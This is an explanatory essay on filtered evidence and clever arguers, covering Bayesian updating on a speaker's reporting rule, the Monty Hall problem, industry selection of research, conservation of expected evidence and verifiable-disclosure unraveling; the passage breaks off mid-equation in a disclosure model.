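# Filtered evidence, clever arguers and arguments selected for persuasiveness

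## What are filtered evidence and clever arguers?

Filtered evidence is evidence that reached a listener because it favoured, or opposed, some conclusion. Advertisements consist largely of it, and so does a drug company's brochure that cites the successful trials and leaves out the others. *Filtered Evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, defines the term in much the same way and adds that such evidence can mislead badly but still be useful to a careful reader. Economists study it under the heading of disclosure, and statisticians encounter it as publication bias. A clever arguer produces filtered evidence on purpose, by choosing a conclusion first and then collecting the best case for it.

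The phrase "clever arguer" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007). Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, describes two sealed boxes up for auction, exactly one of which contains a diamond. There are various signs of which box has the diamond, but none is reliable. For example, diamond boxes have a blue stamp more often than empty ones do, and perhaps diamond boxes are never shiny. A clever arguer offers his services to both owners, and the owner of box B bids higher. The arguer writes at the bottom of a blank sheet that box B contains the diamond. Above that, he then writes that box B has a blue stamp, that box A is shiny, and that box B is lighter than box A. He leaves out every sign that favors box A and reads the sheet to the buyer.

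Yudkowsky argues that once the arguer has written the last line, nothing he adds above it can change how likely it is to be true. Across many copies of this auction, the diamond lies in box A in some fixed fraction of the cases where the sheet ends with "box B". The arguer's conclusion depends on which owner paid more. As Yudkowsky allows, it might still carry a little information about the boxes, since owners who think a good case exists may be more willing to hire an advocate, or owners who fear a weakness may bid higher. If the owners cannot read the signs themselves, the buyer can learn only about their money and bidding habits from the conclusion.

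Yudkowsky contrasts the arguer with a curious inquirer, who writes down all the signs on both boxes, applies the laws of probability, and only then writes at the bottom of her sheet that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond. Her number is useful because it would have been different if the signs had been different. The arguer's conclusion doesn't depend on the signs in this way, even if the two sheets look much alike.

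This settles how the buyer should treat the bottom line. The buyer must still decide what to make of the lines above it, because box B really does have a blue stamp.

### What a blue stamp is worth

Probability theory has a standard way of weighing a sign like the stamp. The buyer starts with a prior, the probability she gives to a claim before she observes anything. Here she has no reason to favour either box, so her odds on box B are even, or 1 to 1. The strength of the stamp as evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 60% of diamond boxes have a blue stamp and 30% of empty ones do. The likelihood ratio is then 2. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior, the probability after the observation, again in the form of odds:

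1:1 × 2:1 = 2:1

So the stamp raises the chance that box B holds the diamond from 1/2 to 2/3. Counting gives the same answer. In 200 auctions, box B holds the diamond 100 times, and 60 of those boxes have a stamp. It is empty the other 100 times, and 30 of those have a stamp. Of the 90 stamped boxes, 60 hold the diamond.

The likelihood ratios of further signs multiply in the same way, provided the signs are independent given the contents of the boxes. Suppose there are twenty such signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and ten point to box B and ten to box A. The curious inquirer multiplies all twenty together and ends at even odds, where she began. The clever arguer mentions only the ten that point to box B. A buyer who takes each one at face value doubles her odds ten times and reaches 1,024 to 1 in favour of box B. If the owner of box A had won the bidding, the same reasoning would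 have led her to 1,024 to 1 in favour of box A.

Every fact the arguer reports is true and is real evidence, and the buyer applied the correct rule at each step. The puzzle is that she still ends up believing whatever the higher bidder wanted, if the arguer has enough signs to pick from. The stamp is evidence, since she would have been right to count it if she had seen it herself. But it has to count differently when she hears about it from someone who went looking for it. How it should count depends on his reporting rule, the procedure that decides which facts he passes on and which he withholds. What he doesn't mention may be evidence too.

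### What gets selected, and by whom

Like the arguer in the parable, the tobacco industry selected facts, but on a large scale. In 1954 an industry committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers, emphasising the research that suited the industry and questioning the rest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a mathematical model of the industry's method. In the model, scientists try to find out whether a new treatment works slightly more often than an old one that succeeds half the time. They run small trials, share results with colleagues and update by the rule just described. Policy makers listen to some of the scientists and to a propagandist, who forwards only those of the scientists' honest results that happen to support the wrong conclusion. Although nobody falsifies anything, for many settings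 of the model the scientists converge on the truth while the policy makers become nearly certain of the falsehood.

In a variant of the model, the propagandist runs its own trials. With enough money to treat 1,000 patients, it does best to run 1,000 trials of one patient each and publish only the failures. If the treatment works 55% of the time, that makes about 450 published failures and no published successes. A single trial of 1,000 patients would very probably have favoured the treatment and left the propagandist with nothing to publish. In the simulations generally, large studies were a good defence because they seldom point the wrong way, and listening to more scientists also helped. But the model's policy makers take each forwarded result at face value, without considering who forwarded it, so the simulations don't test how a warier listener would fare. Weatherall and colleagues rely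 on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, as well as on the simulations, for the claim that the strategy delayed action on smoking.

An advocate can select arguments as well as facts. An argument draws a conclusion from facts, and that step may be bad even when all the facts are true. When the clever arguer remarks that box B is the lighter one, he is right, but he also implies that lighter boxes are more likely to contain diamonds. If he has tried half a dozen such claims on earlier buyers and kept those they liked, then he selected the claims by buyers' tastes, and where diamonds are actually found may have had no effect on which ones he kept.

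Selection can also act on people, by deciding who gets money or a platform. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe a case from cardiology. In the 1970s, doctors believed that irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks and hoped that drugs which suppressed them would save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients died, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks to show instead of years. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker measure. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the American drug regulator should evaluate such drugs, and they cancelled Winkle's contracts when he later found signs of deadly side effects. The funded researchers published a great deal, and their measure became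 the field's default, even among scientists who took no industry money. In 1989, a large randomised trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. One estimate that Holman and Bruner cite puts the deaths in the tens of thousands at least.

Morganroth held his views before the companies came to him, and he kept them. As far as this account goes, nobody bribed anyone into a false opinion. In the simulations that Holman and Bruner ran alongside the history, funding researchers whose methods already favored the drug was enough to move a community of honest researchers towards the wrong treatment, though only if their methods differed to begin with. A listener who asks whether an expert is sincere will often get a truthful yes, but that won't help much, because the selection happened before the expert spoke.

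Evidence is often filtered by people who, unlike the drug companies, aren't trying to promote a particular conclusion. Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side of a scientific question in each round. Policy makers who relied on this journalist still drifted towards the truth, but more slowly, and they did not do better in any setting than policy makers who saw two results drawn at random.

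Stories that spread by word of mouth are filtered with even less planning. Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001), in *Emotional Selection in Memes*, took a random sample of urban legends, wrote versions that differed in how disgusting they were, and asked people which they would pass along. People preferred the most disgusting versions. In a separate study, the same researchers controlled for factors such as whether the story seemed true, and disgust still made people more willing to repeat it. Heath told Stanford Magazine (*Legendary Subjects*) that the legends survive "because they punch emotional buttons". Each person in the chain may believe the story and mean well, but the person at the end still receives a heavily filtered sample, with no advocate to be suspicious of.

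### Withholding, lying and persuading

The clever arguer misleads without lying. In Yudkowsky's companion essay *A Rational Argument* (2007), a campaign manager has a candidate for mayor who compares well with his rivals on 15 of the 16 questions in a newspaper's questionnaire. The exception is Question 11, which asks whether he has ever been a supervillain. The manager considers printing the questionnaire without it, which would leave every printed answer true. Yudkowsky puts the fault earlier than the deletion, when the manager asked himself whether the questionnaire was favourable before deciding whether to publish it. On this view, even the complete questionnaire would count as filtered evidence if he would have discarded a less flattering one.

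Selectively presented facts may do more harm in practice than falsehoods, if only because they are more common. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated how links shared on the site affected the willingness of about 233 million American users to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view, but few people saw them, while stories highlighting rare deaths after vaccination were among the most viewed on the site. The estimated total effect of unflagged material that encouraged doubt was 46 times larger than that of the flagged falsehoods. The exact multiple is somewhat uncertain because these are predicted effects on intentions, and some of the unflagged material was inaccurate.

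Similarly, an argument's soundness can differ from its persuasiveness. Soundness here means how well an argument supports its conclusion (logicians use the word more narrowly, for a valid argument with true premises), and persuasiveness means how much it sways its audience. Yudkowsky gives an example: all rectangles are quadrilaterals, all squares are quadrilaterals, therefore all squares are rectangles. The premises and conclusion are all true, and a hurried reader will probably accept the argument. But the premises don't support the conclusion, since the same reasoning would show that all rhombuses are rectangles, which is false. Persuasiveness depends on the audience as much as on the argument, and an advocate who tests his arguments on audiences selects for it directly. How often the arguments he selects are also sound depends on how well those audiences can tell sound arguments from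 unsound ones.

Yudkowsky says that nobody can build an honest rational case for a candidate chosen in advance. In his view, the campaign manager can be honest only by comparing the candidates before anyone hires him, offering his services to the one who comes out best, and printing the checklist he used. A reader of the essay objected that mathematicians often begin with the theorem they hope to prove and work backwards to a proof. That objection seems right, and it narrows the claim. A proof contains everything one needs to check it, so its origin makes no difference. But when a case rests on the balance of evidence, a reader can check every item in it and still not know what the author left out. Another reader made roughly this reply. Most questions people argue about outside mathematics depend on the balance of evidence.

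### The arguer inside, and the arguer across the table

The American philosopher C.S. Peirce criticized reasoning toward fixed conclusions before Yudkowsky wrote his parable, and called it "sham reasoning". *C.S. Peirce on "Sham Reasoning"* (Lyceum Institute, 2024) reproduces the passage. Peirce wrote that people learn to look ahead to where a method will lead before they agree to follow it, so the conclusion determines the reasoning. He had some sympathy for this in questions of conduct but none in science, where inquirers must commit themselves to the experiment before they know its result. Peirce was describing people who deceive themselves, and Yudkowsky also meant his essay mainly as advice about one's own thinking. His example is a driver who hears the brakes squeal, doesn't want to pay for new ones, and looks for reasons why the car might be fine. No one hired the driver to argue for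 that conclusion, and the reasons may be good, but the chance of an accident depends on the rule that the driver used to pick the conclusion, which was never to repair anything expensive.

People find it easier to apply this idea to others than to themselves. Yudkowsky anticipated this, and ended *The Bottom Line* by warning that "My opponent is a clever arguer" is itself a clever argument, which anyone can use to keep the beliefs they started with. If even the cleverest arguer says the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. In a comment under the campaign essay, Yudkowsky wrote, "Valid evidence is valid, whatever the motives of the one who cites it".

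In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls telling an acquaintance how intelligent people use their skill in argument to defend what they already think. The next time Yudkowsky said something unwelcome, the man accused him of being a sophisticated arguer, without pointing to a flaw in anything he had said. Yudkowsky calls this a Fully General Counterargument, an objection that works equally well against every claim and therefore gives no information about any of them. One anecdote doesn't show that the habit is common. The essay also cites an experimental study by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that politically knowledgeable people were more prone than others to look for flaws in unwelcome arguments and accept welcome ones uncritically.

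A listener who discounts only her opponents' arguments is filtering the evidence herself, because she accepts or rejects it according to the conclusion it supports. The buyer at the auction is in a better position because she knows both that somebody paid the man with the sheet of paper and that the stamp is really there. Her odds on box B may end up above or below even. To work out which, she has to consider what other evidence he would have mentioned if it existed.

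## How should a belief change when someone else chose the evidence?

The buyer at the auction should update on the fact that this arguer told her about the blue stamp, which is a different event from box B having a blue stamp. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the sequel to the diamond parable, gives the general rule. A listener should condition on a speaker with a particular reporting rule having said the sentence, and not only on the sentence being true. The likelihood ratio she needs is

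P(he says this, if the claim is true) ÷ P(he says this, if the claim is false)

If the arguer were certain to mention a stamp on box B whenever there was one, hearing about it would give the buyer exactly as much evidence as seeing it. The buyer would still have to work out what to infer from the arguer's silence about other signs.

### Ten flips of a coin

Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. He flips it ten times and tells the listener that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads, he writes, "could be almost anything", depending on how he chose which flips to report.

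Suppose he chose flips 4, 6 and 9 before he saw any results, and would have reported them however they landed. Each head is twice as likely from a heads-biased coin as from a tails-biased one, so the likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The prior odds are even, so the posterior probability that the coin is heads-biased is 8/9, or about 89%. The other seven flips don't matter, because the listener has learned nothing about them.

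Suppose instead that he reports every head. Then she can also infer from the same sentence that the other seven flips were tails. Each tail has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, so the combined ratio is 2³ × (1/2)⁷ = 1/16. Her posterior is 1/17, or about 6%.

Now suppose that he wants her to think the coin favours heads. Whenever there are at least three heads, he names three of them, picked at random, and otherwise he says nothing. She then learns only that there were at least three heads. Which three he names doesn't matter, because he was as likely to name flips 4, 6 and 9 as any other three heads, whichever way the coin is biased. The probability of fewer than three heads in ten flips is (1 + 20 + 180)/59,049, or about 0.3%, for a heads-biased coin and (1,024 + 5,120 + 11,520)/59,049, or about 29.9%, for a tails-biased coin. So he can make his report 99.7% of the time with the first coin and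 70.1% of the time with the second. The likelihood ratio is 1.42 and the posterior is about 0.59.

Small details of the rule can matter a lot. If he named the first three heads he came to, then flips 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 must have been tails. With three heads and six tails, the posterior is 1/9. If he worked backwards from the tenth flip, the posterior would be 1/3.

### The game-show host

The same method solves the Monty Hall problem. There is a prize behind one of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 and reveals an empty room. Yudkowsky points out that whether the contestant should switch to door 3 depends on the host's rule for opening doors, and describes three hosts.

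One host always opens a door that the contestant didn't pick and that has no prize behind it, tossing a coin if there are two such doors. If the contestant picked door 1, this host opens door 2 half the time when the prize is behind door 1 and every time when it is behind door 3. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 2 if the prize is behind door 3, so the contestant should switch, and will win two times out of three.

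Another host opens door 2 whatever is behind it. He would have opened it whether the prize was behind door 1 or door 3, so the prize is still equally likely to be behind either, and switching gains nothing. A third host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, so switching always loses.

Many people who hear the standard version of the puzzle say that doors 1 and 3 are equally likely. According to Yudkowsky, they have updated on room 2 being empty but not on the host's decision to open its door.

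The assumption about the coin toss matters too. If the host opens door 2 with probability q when he has a free choice, the probability that the prize is behind door 1 is q/(1 + q) once he opens door 2. This is 1/3 when q is 1/2, 0 if he avoids door 2 whenever he can, and 1/2 if he always prefers it. The contestant usually doesn't know q, but she doesn't need it to decide, because door 1 is never the better choice.

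### When the reporting rule doesn't matter

Updating on what someone said is much easier than updating on the fact that he said it, because it takes no theory of how the speaker chose what to say. It also gives the right answer when the report was equally likely in every state of the world that fits it, since hearing the report then carries no more information than the fact that it is true. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random", where a coarse report is one that narrows down the possibilities without singling one out.

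The speaker who names any three heads violates this condition. If flips 4, 6 and 9 were the only heads, he was certain to name them. If all ten flips were heads, he had 120 sets of three to choose from, so the chance that he would name these three was 1 in 120. He is therefore most likely to name these three when there are few other heads, which is why the right answer is 0.59 and not 8/9.

*Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen et al., 2015) gives an example with a fair die. The thrower sees the result and truthfully announces either that it is between 1 and 4 or that it is between 3 and 6. If it is a 3 or a 4, both are true and he picks one at random. In 6,000 throws, he will announce "between 1 and 4" about 3,000 times, after about 1,000 ones, 1,000 twos, 500 threes and 500 fours. So when he makes that announcement, the probability is 1/3 each for a 1 and a 2, and 1/6 each for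 a 3 and a 4. Someone who updates only on the number being between 1 and 4, and ignores how he chose the announcement, will give each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4.

Grünwald and Halpern proved in *Updating Probabilities* (2003) that the condition is guaranteed to hold, whatever the probabilities, only if exactly one possible report is true in each state of the world. A speaker who must say how flip 4 landed meets this requirement, because only one of his two possible reports can be true, so a listener has good reason to ask her own questions. The condition can also hold when more than one possible report would be true, for instance if the speaker randomly picks which flips to look at, without knowing how they landed, and reports what he finds.

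The die-thrower can truthfully make either announcement after rolling a 3, and the host can open either door when the contestant has picked the prize. Grünwald and Halpern showed that in such puzzles, except in degenerate cases, no reporting rule makes it right to update only on what was reported, whatever the report. For example, if the contestant picks door 1 and the host always opens door 2 when he can, a contestant who sees door 2 open is right to call the remaining doors equally likely. But if this host opens door 3, the prize must be behind door 2, and someone who updated only on door 3 being empty would still give that a 50% chance.

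Medical researchers run into the same problem when patients drop out of a trial. If the patients who left would have responded to the drug just as the others did, the researchers can ignore the gaps in their data. If patients left because the drug wasn't working, the remaining results are filtered evidence, even though no one set out to filter them. Grünwald and Halpern mention a study in which physicians judged that the drug's effect on the dropouts was very different. They also report a result by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that the reports alone can never show that it is wrong to ignore how they were selected. To learn that, a listener needs other knowledge, about the world or about the speaker.

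### When the listener doesn't know the rule

Usually the listener has only a rough idea of how the speaker chose what to say. The natural approach is to treat the reporting rule as another unknown and average over the possibilities. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the coin-flipper picked three flips at random and reported how they landed, that he reports all heads, or that he names any three heads he can find. The report is also evidence about the rule, so she shouldn't simply average the posteriors of 8/9, 1/17 and 0.59 that the three rules give. The chance of hearing about exactly three heads is about 17% under the first rule, 14% under the second and 85% under the third. After the report, she should therefore give the rules probabilities of about 14%, 12% and 74%. Weighting the posteriors accordingly, she gets a probability of 0.57 that the coin favours heads.

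Statisticians handle patient dropout in a similar way. Grünwald and Halpern describe a method in which the researcher puts a prior on how far the data depart from the ignorable case.

Averaging is only as good as the list of rules and their weights, and both can be hard to specify in conversation. In an essay on polarization in Phenomenal World, someone flips a fair coin, looks at it, and says with a slight grin, "You might want to think about heads." He may be giving a hint, trying to trick the listener, or expecting her to suspect a trick. It isn't obvious what probability she should put on heads.

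One alternative is to give a range of probabilities instead of a single number. De Cooman and Zaffalon (2003), in *Updating with Incomplete Observations*, assume complete ignorance of how the reports were selected and derive an updating rule that gives weaker conclusions, which sometimes don't settle what to do. In the Monty Hall problem, they do. If the contestant knows only that the host must open an empty door she didn't pick, she can conclude only that the probability that the prize is behind her own door is between 0 and 1/2, but that is enough to justify switching.

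Van Ommen and colleagues instead look for the single answer that does best in the worst case, where the speaker selects his reports to make the listener's predictions as bad as possible. For the die, that answer gives 1/3 each to 1 and 2 and 1/6 each to 3 and 4, the same probabilities as if the thrower had chosen at random. They admit that real speakers rarely try to be as uninformative as possible. A company, for example, wants to look good. They defend the worst-case answer on the grounds that it limits the listener's expected loss even when she has no idea what the speaker is doing. But a listener who knows which way the company leans would be ignoring that information if she used the worst-case answer.

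Grünwald and Halpern mention the cruder option of ignoring the new information entirely. They say that in many situations this does better than updating on the content alone. In the standard Monty Hall problem, a contestant who ignores the open door still gives her own door the correct probability of 1/3.

### How a weak case can lower belief

When a speaker presents his case a piece at a time, the listener also has to interpret when he stops. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the buyer should lower her estimate as soon as she learns that a clever arguer is about to speak, then raise it again with each good point. Another commenter, "g", objected with a thought experiment in which the arguer announces that the diamond is in box B, says he will explain why, and is immediately struck by lightning. The buyer has learned almost nothing, so her estimate should still be about 1/2,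 which means she can't have been right to lower it beforehand.

Yudkowsky replied along the same lines. In his account the probability starts at 1/2, rises as the arguer makes his points, and drops sharply when he says "Therefore...", because he has no more points to make. The coin shows this in numbers. Suppose the speaker reads out every head, in random order, and then stops. The listener's probability that the coin favours heads goes as follows:

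| Heads named so far | While he may still go on | If he stops there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

If she had no idea which way the coin leaned, she would expect five heads out of ten, so if the report stops at five heads, her estimate returns to where it started. The commenter g made the general point that an estimate should stay the same if the case is as good as one would expect from this arguer when the evidence is balanced, and rise or fall if the case is better or worse. He added that the listener can often start judging before the end, because people tend to lead with their best points.

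Gwern's *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a set of notes by a pseudonymous essayist, extends this from the number of arguments to their strength. In its model, the strength of arguments varies around an average. If a listener hears arguments at random, any argument stronger than she expected should move her towards the claim. If the speaker picks his best ones, the arguments he leaves out must all be weaker than those he gives, and she should take the unheard arguments into account too. Statisticians call such data censored, because she knows only that the missing values fall below some limit.

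The notes include a worked example by one of Gwern's correspondents. The strength of arguments for a claim follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 and an average of 1.05 if the claim is true or 0.95 if it is false. An advocate who has ten arguments presents his four best, with strengths of 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07. All four are above average even for a true claim, and if the listener had come across them at random they would favour the claim by about 2.3 to 1. But the six he kept back are all weaker than 1.07. An argument has a 54% chance of being that weak if the claim is true and a 73% chance if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 0.74. The combined ratio for the six is 0.17, which brings the ratio for all ten arguments to 0.40. A listener who began at 50% should now be below 30%.

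If the advocate had only six arguments and kept back two, the same four arguments have a likelihood ratio of 1.29 in favour of the claim. So the listener's conclusion depends on how many arguments she thinks he had to choose from. An advocate who has spent years looking for arguments should have to produce better ones than someone who has just started. The same correspondent pointed out that this applies to people with unpopular opinions, who have often spent a long time collecting arguments for them.

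Gwern offered the model as a possible explanation for the "backfire effect", in which people who read a correction become more confident of the mistake. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported the effect in 2010, in experiments with mock news articles. If readers assume that a correction is the best its side can do, and it looks weak, they might reasonably become more confident. But the effect may not be common enough to need explaining. The notes also cite several studies that found no backfire, including Haglin's 2017 attempt to reproduce a later Nyhan and Reifler experiment about flu vaccines. Gwern rates the idea "unlikely". The arithmetic is right whether or not people behave this way, because it concerns how they should change their beliefs if they have good reason to think the speaker gave his best arguments.

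An advocate's weak arguments for a claim may not be good evidence against it. Gwern raised the possibility that the advocate gives them for another reason, such as poor judgement about which arguments are good. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay went further and imagined an arguer whom the owner of box B has paid to argue absurdly for box A. A buyer who treats those arguments as evidence against box A then does what the owner of box B wants. The commenter concluded that nobody should lower their estimate because of a bad argument unless they have independent evidence about which side the arguer is on. That seems right when someone might be playing such a trick, but in ordinary cases, like a salesman recommending his own product, the arguer's side is usually clear.

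A speaker's silence also tells a listener nothing if the listener already knows what was left out. Yudkowsky warns that people annoyed by an argument against their side usually know the subject already, including their own side's best points. They can't suppose that the speaker is hiding some further fact in their favour, so the fact he mentioned counts in full.

### Why a careful listener can't expect to be led

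It may seem that an advocate who always argues for the same conclusion must push a listener towards it on average. For a listener who allows for the filter, this is impossible by her own lights. The reason is a simple consequence of probability theory, for which Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) is named. For any claim H and any observation E that may or may not occur,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

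A person's prior is the average of her possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each one is. If seeing evidence E would raise her probability for hypothesis H, then not seeing E must lower it.

Yudkowsky uses the witch trials as an example of breaking this rule. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of many accused witches, observed that accusers took a woman's fleeing as proof of guilt, but if she stayed, they said the devil had kept her from fleeing. Because they would have concluded that she was guilty either way, her choice gave them no evidence.

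The coin-flipper from the earlier example names three heads whenever he can. Before he speaks, there is an 85% chance that he will report three heads and raise the listener's probability from 0.50 to 0.59. There is a 15% chance that he will stay silent, which means there were fewer than three heads, and her probability should then fall to about 0.01. The weighted average is exactly 0.50. He can be fairly sure of moving her a little in the direction he wants, but he risks moving her a long way in the other direction. The LessWrong wiki's entry on the same law describes this trade-off in general terms: if strong evidence one way is unlikely, weak evidence the other way must be likely.

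The philosopher Bernhard Salow used a similar idea in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* to argue that people can't knowingly bias their own inquiries. Derek Parfit had suggested that someone who wants to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow replied that a reader who knows which books she picked already expects them to make a good case. If the facts in a creationist book are less impressive than she expected, she should become more confident of evolution. Similarly, a juror who has just heard a fairly compelling case from the prosecution should keep an open mind, because she knew that she would hear only incriminating facts at this stage. Or suppose that someone who wants reassurance asks a loyal friend to tell her if she is popular and to say nothing if she isn't. She would learn from the friend's silence that she isn't popular.

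Salow also considers an investigator who hopes to show that a coin favours heads and decides to toss it until heads are ahead. He knows the coin doesn't favour tails, so heads are certain to get ahead eventually. But that doesn't guarantee him evidence that the coin favours heads. If heads don't take the lead until the score is 50 to 49, the sequence looks much more like one from a fair coin. Even a lead of 4 to 3 is slight evidence that the coin is fair, if the alternative is a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time.

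The law protects a listener only as far as she is right about the reporting rule. Suppose she believes the speaker chose flips 4, 6 and 9 in advance, when in fact he looks for any three heads, and she draws no conclusion if he stays silent. Her belief will rise to 8/9 in 85% of cases and stay at 1/2 in the rest, averaging 0.83. She doesn't expect to be led in any particular direction, but the speaker, who knows his own rule, can predict that she will be. Salow says people probably make too little allowance for selection, so reading one-sided books might sway them after all.

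The law also applies only to a listener's expectations about her own beliefs. *Information Validates the Prior*, an economics article on people who start from different priors, proves that one person will generally expect better information to bring another person's opinion closer to her own. Suppose Anne is 80% sure that the coin favours heads and Bob is at 50%. Anne thinks the next flip has a 60% chance of being heads. Heads would move Bob to 2/3 and tails would move him to 1/3, so she expects him to end up at about 53% on average. Bob expects to end up at 50% on average. So an advocate who sincerely believes in her case can reasonably expect a fair test to move people towards her view, and her confidence that it will shouldn't worry them.

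### Arguments, and listeners who haven't thought of everything

So far the speaker has reported facts, such as which flips were heads. When he offers an argument instead, it is less clear what the listener should condition on. Probability theory in its usual form describes a reasoner who has already drawn every consequence of what she knows, so she is certain of every theorem and no proof could teach her anything. Real people do learn from arguments, which can show them that their beliefs imply something they hadn't noticed.

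A listener can evaluate a fact by estimating how often she would see it if the claim were false, but to evaluate an argument she has to estimate how often a motivated search would find one that looks this convincing to her when the claim is false. This depends on the speaker's rule for choosing what to present and on her own mistakes in judging arguments. She also needs to know what better arguments the speaker would have found if they existed, which may be as hard to work out as the original question.

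Abram Demski gave a precise version of this kind of difficulty in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*. He showed that the following assumptions about a listener can't all hold, though each seems reasonable. Her probabilities are consistent with one another, and she calculates them with a computer program. She believes that the speaker is honest, so she is certain of anything he asserts. She also gives at least a small probability to any pattern of assertions that a program could produce.

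The speaker in the proof recites theorems of arithmetic, which are statements that follow from a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. One of the listener's hypotheses is that he will eventually recite all of these theorems and nothing else. This hypothesis keeps making correct predictions, so at some point its probability can rise above 50%. From then on, she thinks he is more than 50% likely to assert any given theorem. Since she believes he is honest, she must also think the theorem is more than 50% likely to be true. If the axioms refute a statement, its negation is a theorem, so she must give the statement less than 50%. Her program would therefore separate all the theorems from all the refutable statements. Logicians have proved that no program can do this if the axioms are consistent.

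One commenter on the essay asked why the listener couldn't be wrong about which statements are theorems. Demski answered that if she is more than 50% sure of a hypothesis on which the speaker will assert a given theorem, she is already committed to giving that theorem more than 50%. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for consequences of her beliefs that she hasn't worked out yet. Another commenter thought the result had nothing to do with filtered evidence, because nobody can perfectly model a speaker as complicated as themselves, whether he is honest or not. Demski partly agreed, saying that he had come across the problem while thinking about filtered evidence but that researchers would do better to treat it as a limit on how open-minded a prior can be. The objection has some force, since the speaker in the proof isn't trying to promote any conclusion. But the proof does show that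 a listener can't always follow the rule of modelling both the facts and the speaker, even in principle.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply to Demski, describes a reader who faces two camps of news sources, each trying to persuade her, and doesn't know how reliable any source is. If one camp convinces her, she will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's not. The post asserts that forming rational opinions in this situation is sometimes computationally impossible. Commenters asked for a mathematical statement and a proof. One pointed out that approximate updating is feasible as long as none of the probabilities gets too close to 0 or 1, and another that a reader can often look up the law or the court ruling herself.

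The difference between facts and arguments also affects the claim that a careful listener can't expect to be led. In a footnote, Salow sets aside "armchair inquiry", in which people look for no new evidence but try to work out what their existing evidence supported all along. His formal proof doesn't straightforwardly cover such inquiry. He leaves open whether someone could knowingly bias it, though he suspects this would be much harder than it sounds.

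## When does a self-interested speaker end up revealing the truth?

To judge a clever arguer's report, a listener needs to know how the arguer decides what to report, and the arguer is unlikely to say. Economists try to infer this rule from his interests. They assume that the speaker, or sender, picks the rule that serves him best, and that the listener, or receiver, knows what he wants and allows for it. The two are in equilibrium when neither could do better by changing only their own strategy. In verifiable disclosure, the sender may withhold facts but cannot falsify them. Around 1980, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, such a sender will reveal everything, even facts he would rather hide.

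### Why silence unravels

Suppose a seller knows the quality of his product, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. He can prove the quality to a buyer at no cost, or he can say nothing. The more highly she rates the product, the more she will pay.

If every seller kept quiet, the buyer would learn nothing from silence and would assume the average quality, 3. A seller with a 4 or a 5 can do better by proving it. Once those sellers speak, only sellers with a 1, a 2 or a 3 are still silent, and their average is 2. Now the seller with a 3 should prove it too, which brings the average down to 1.5, so the seller with a 2 also speaks up. Silence then means 1. The buyer learns the quality in every case, and economists call the process unraveling.

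Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman with any number of facts about his product. The salesman can be as vague as he likes, as long as what he says is true. If he says the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed it by much.

The proof relies on the same law as the conservation of expected evidence. The salesman could always lay out all the facts, and the buyer would then make the estimate they justify, so anything else he chooses to say must leave her with an estimate at least as high. But a buyer who understands his strategy can't overestimate the product on average. Since her estimate is never too low, it can never be too high either.

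Milgrom also had to rule out an outcome in which the buyer decides to ignore everything the salesman says, so he says nothing useful. Milgrom thought it unreasonable to expect a buyer to ignore precise information once she had it. In the remaining equilibrium, she assumes the worst consistent with what she has heard. The buyer at the diamond auction could do the same if she knew that the arguer had checked exactly twenty signs and could prove the result of each. She would count the ten he left out as evidence for box A and return to even odds.

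### Senders who may have nothing to show

The argument requires the receiver to know that the sender has evidence. Milgrom noted that in his model the buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested a model in which she couldn't verify this, and in 1985 Ronald Dye developed one in which the sender sometimes has no evidence and can't prove that he has none.

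Suppose that quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and that the seller has proof of it half the time. Let x be the buyer's estimate when he says nothing. A seller with proof will show it if the quality is above x and hide it if it is below. The silent sellers therefore include the half of all sellers who have no proof, whose products have an average quality of 1/2, and a further x/2 of all sellers who are hiding something, whose products average x/2. The buyer's estimate has to match the average over everyone who is silent:

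x = (1/2 × 1/2 + x/2 × x/2) ÷ (1/2 + x/2)

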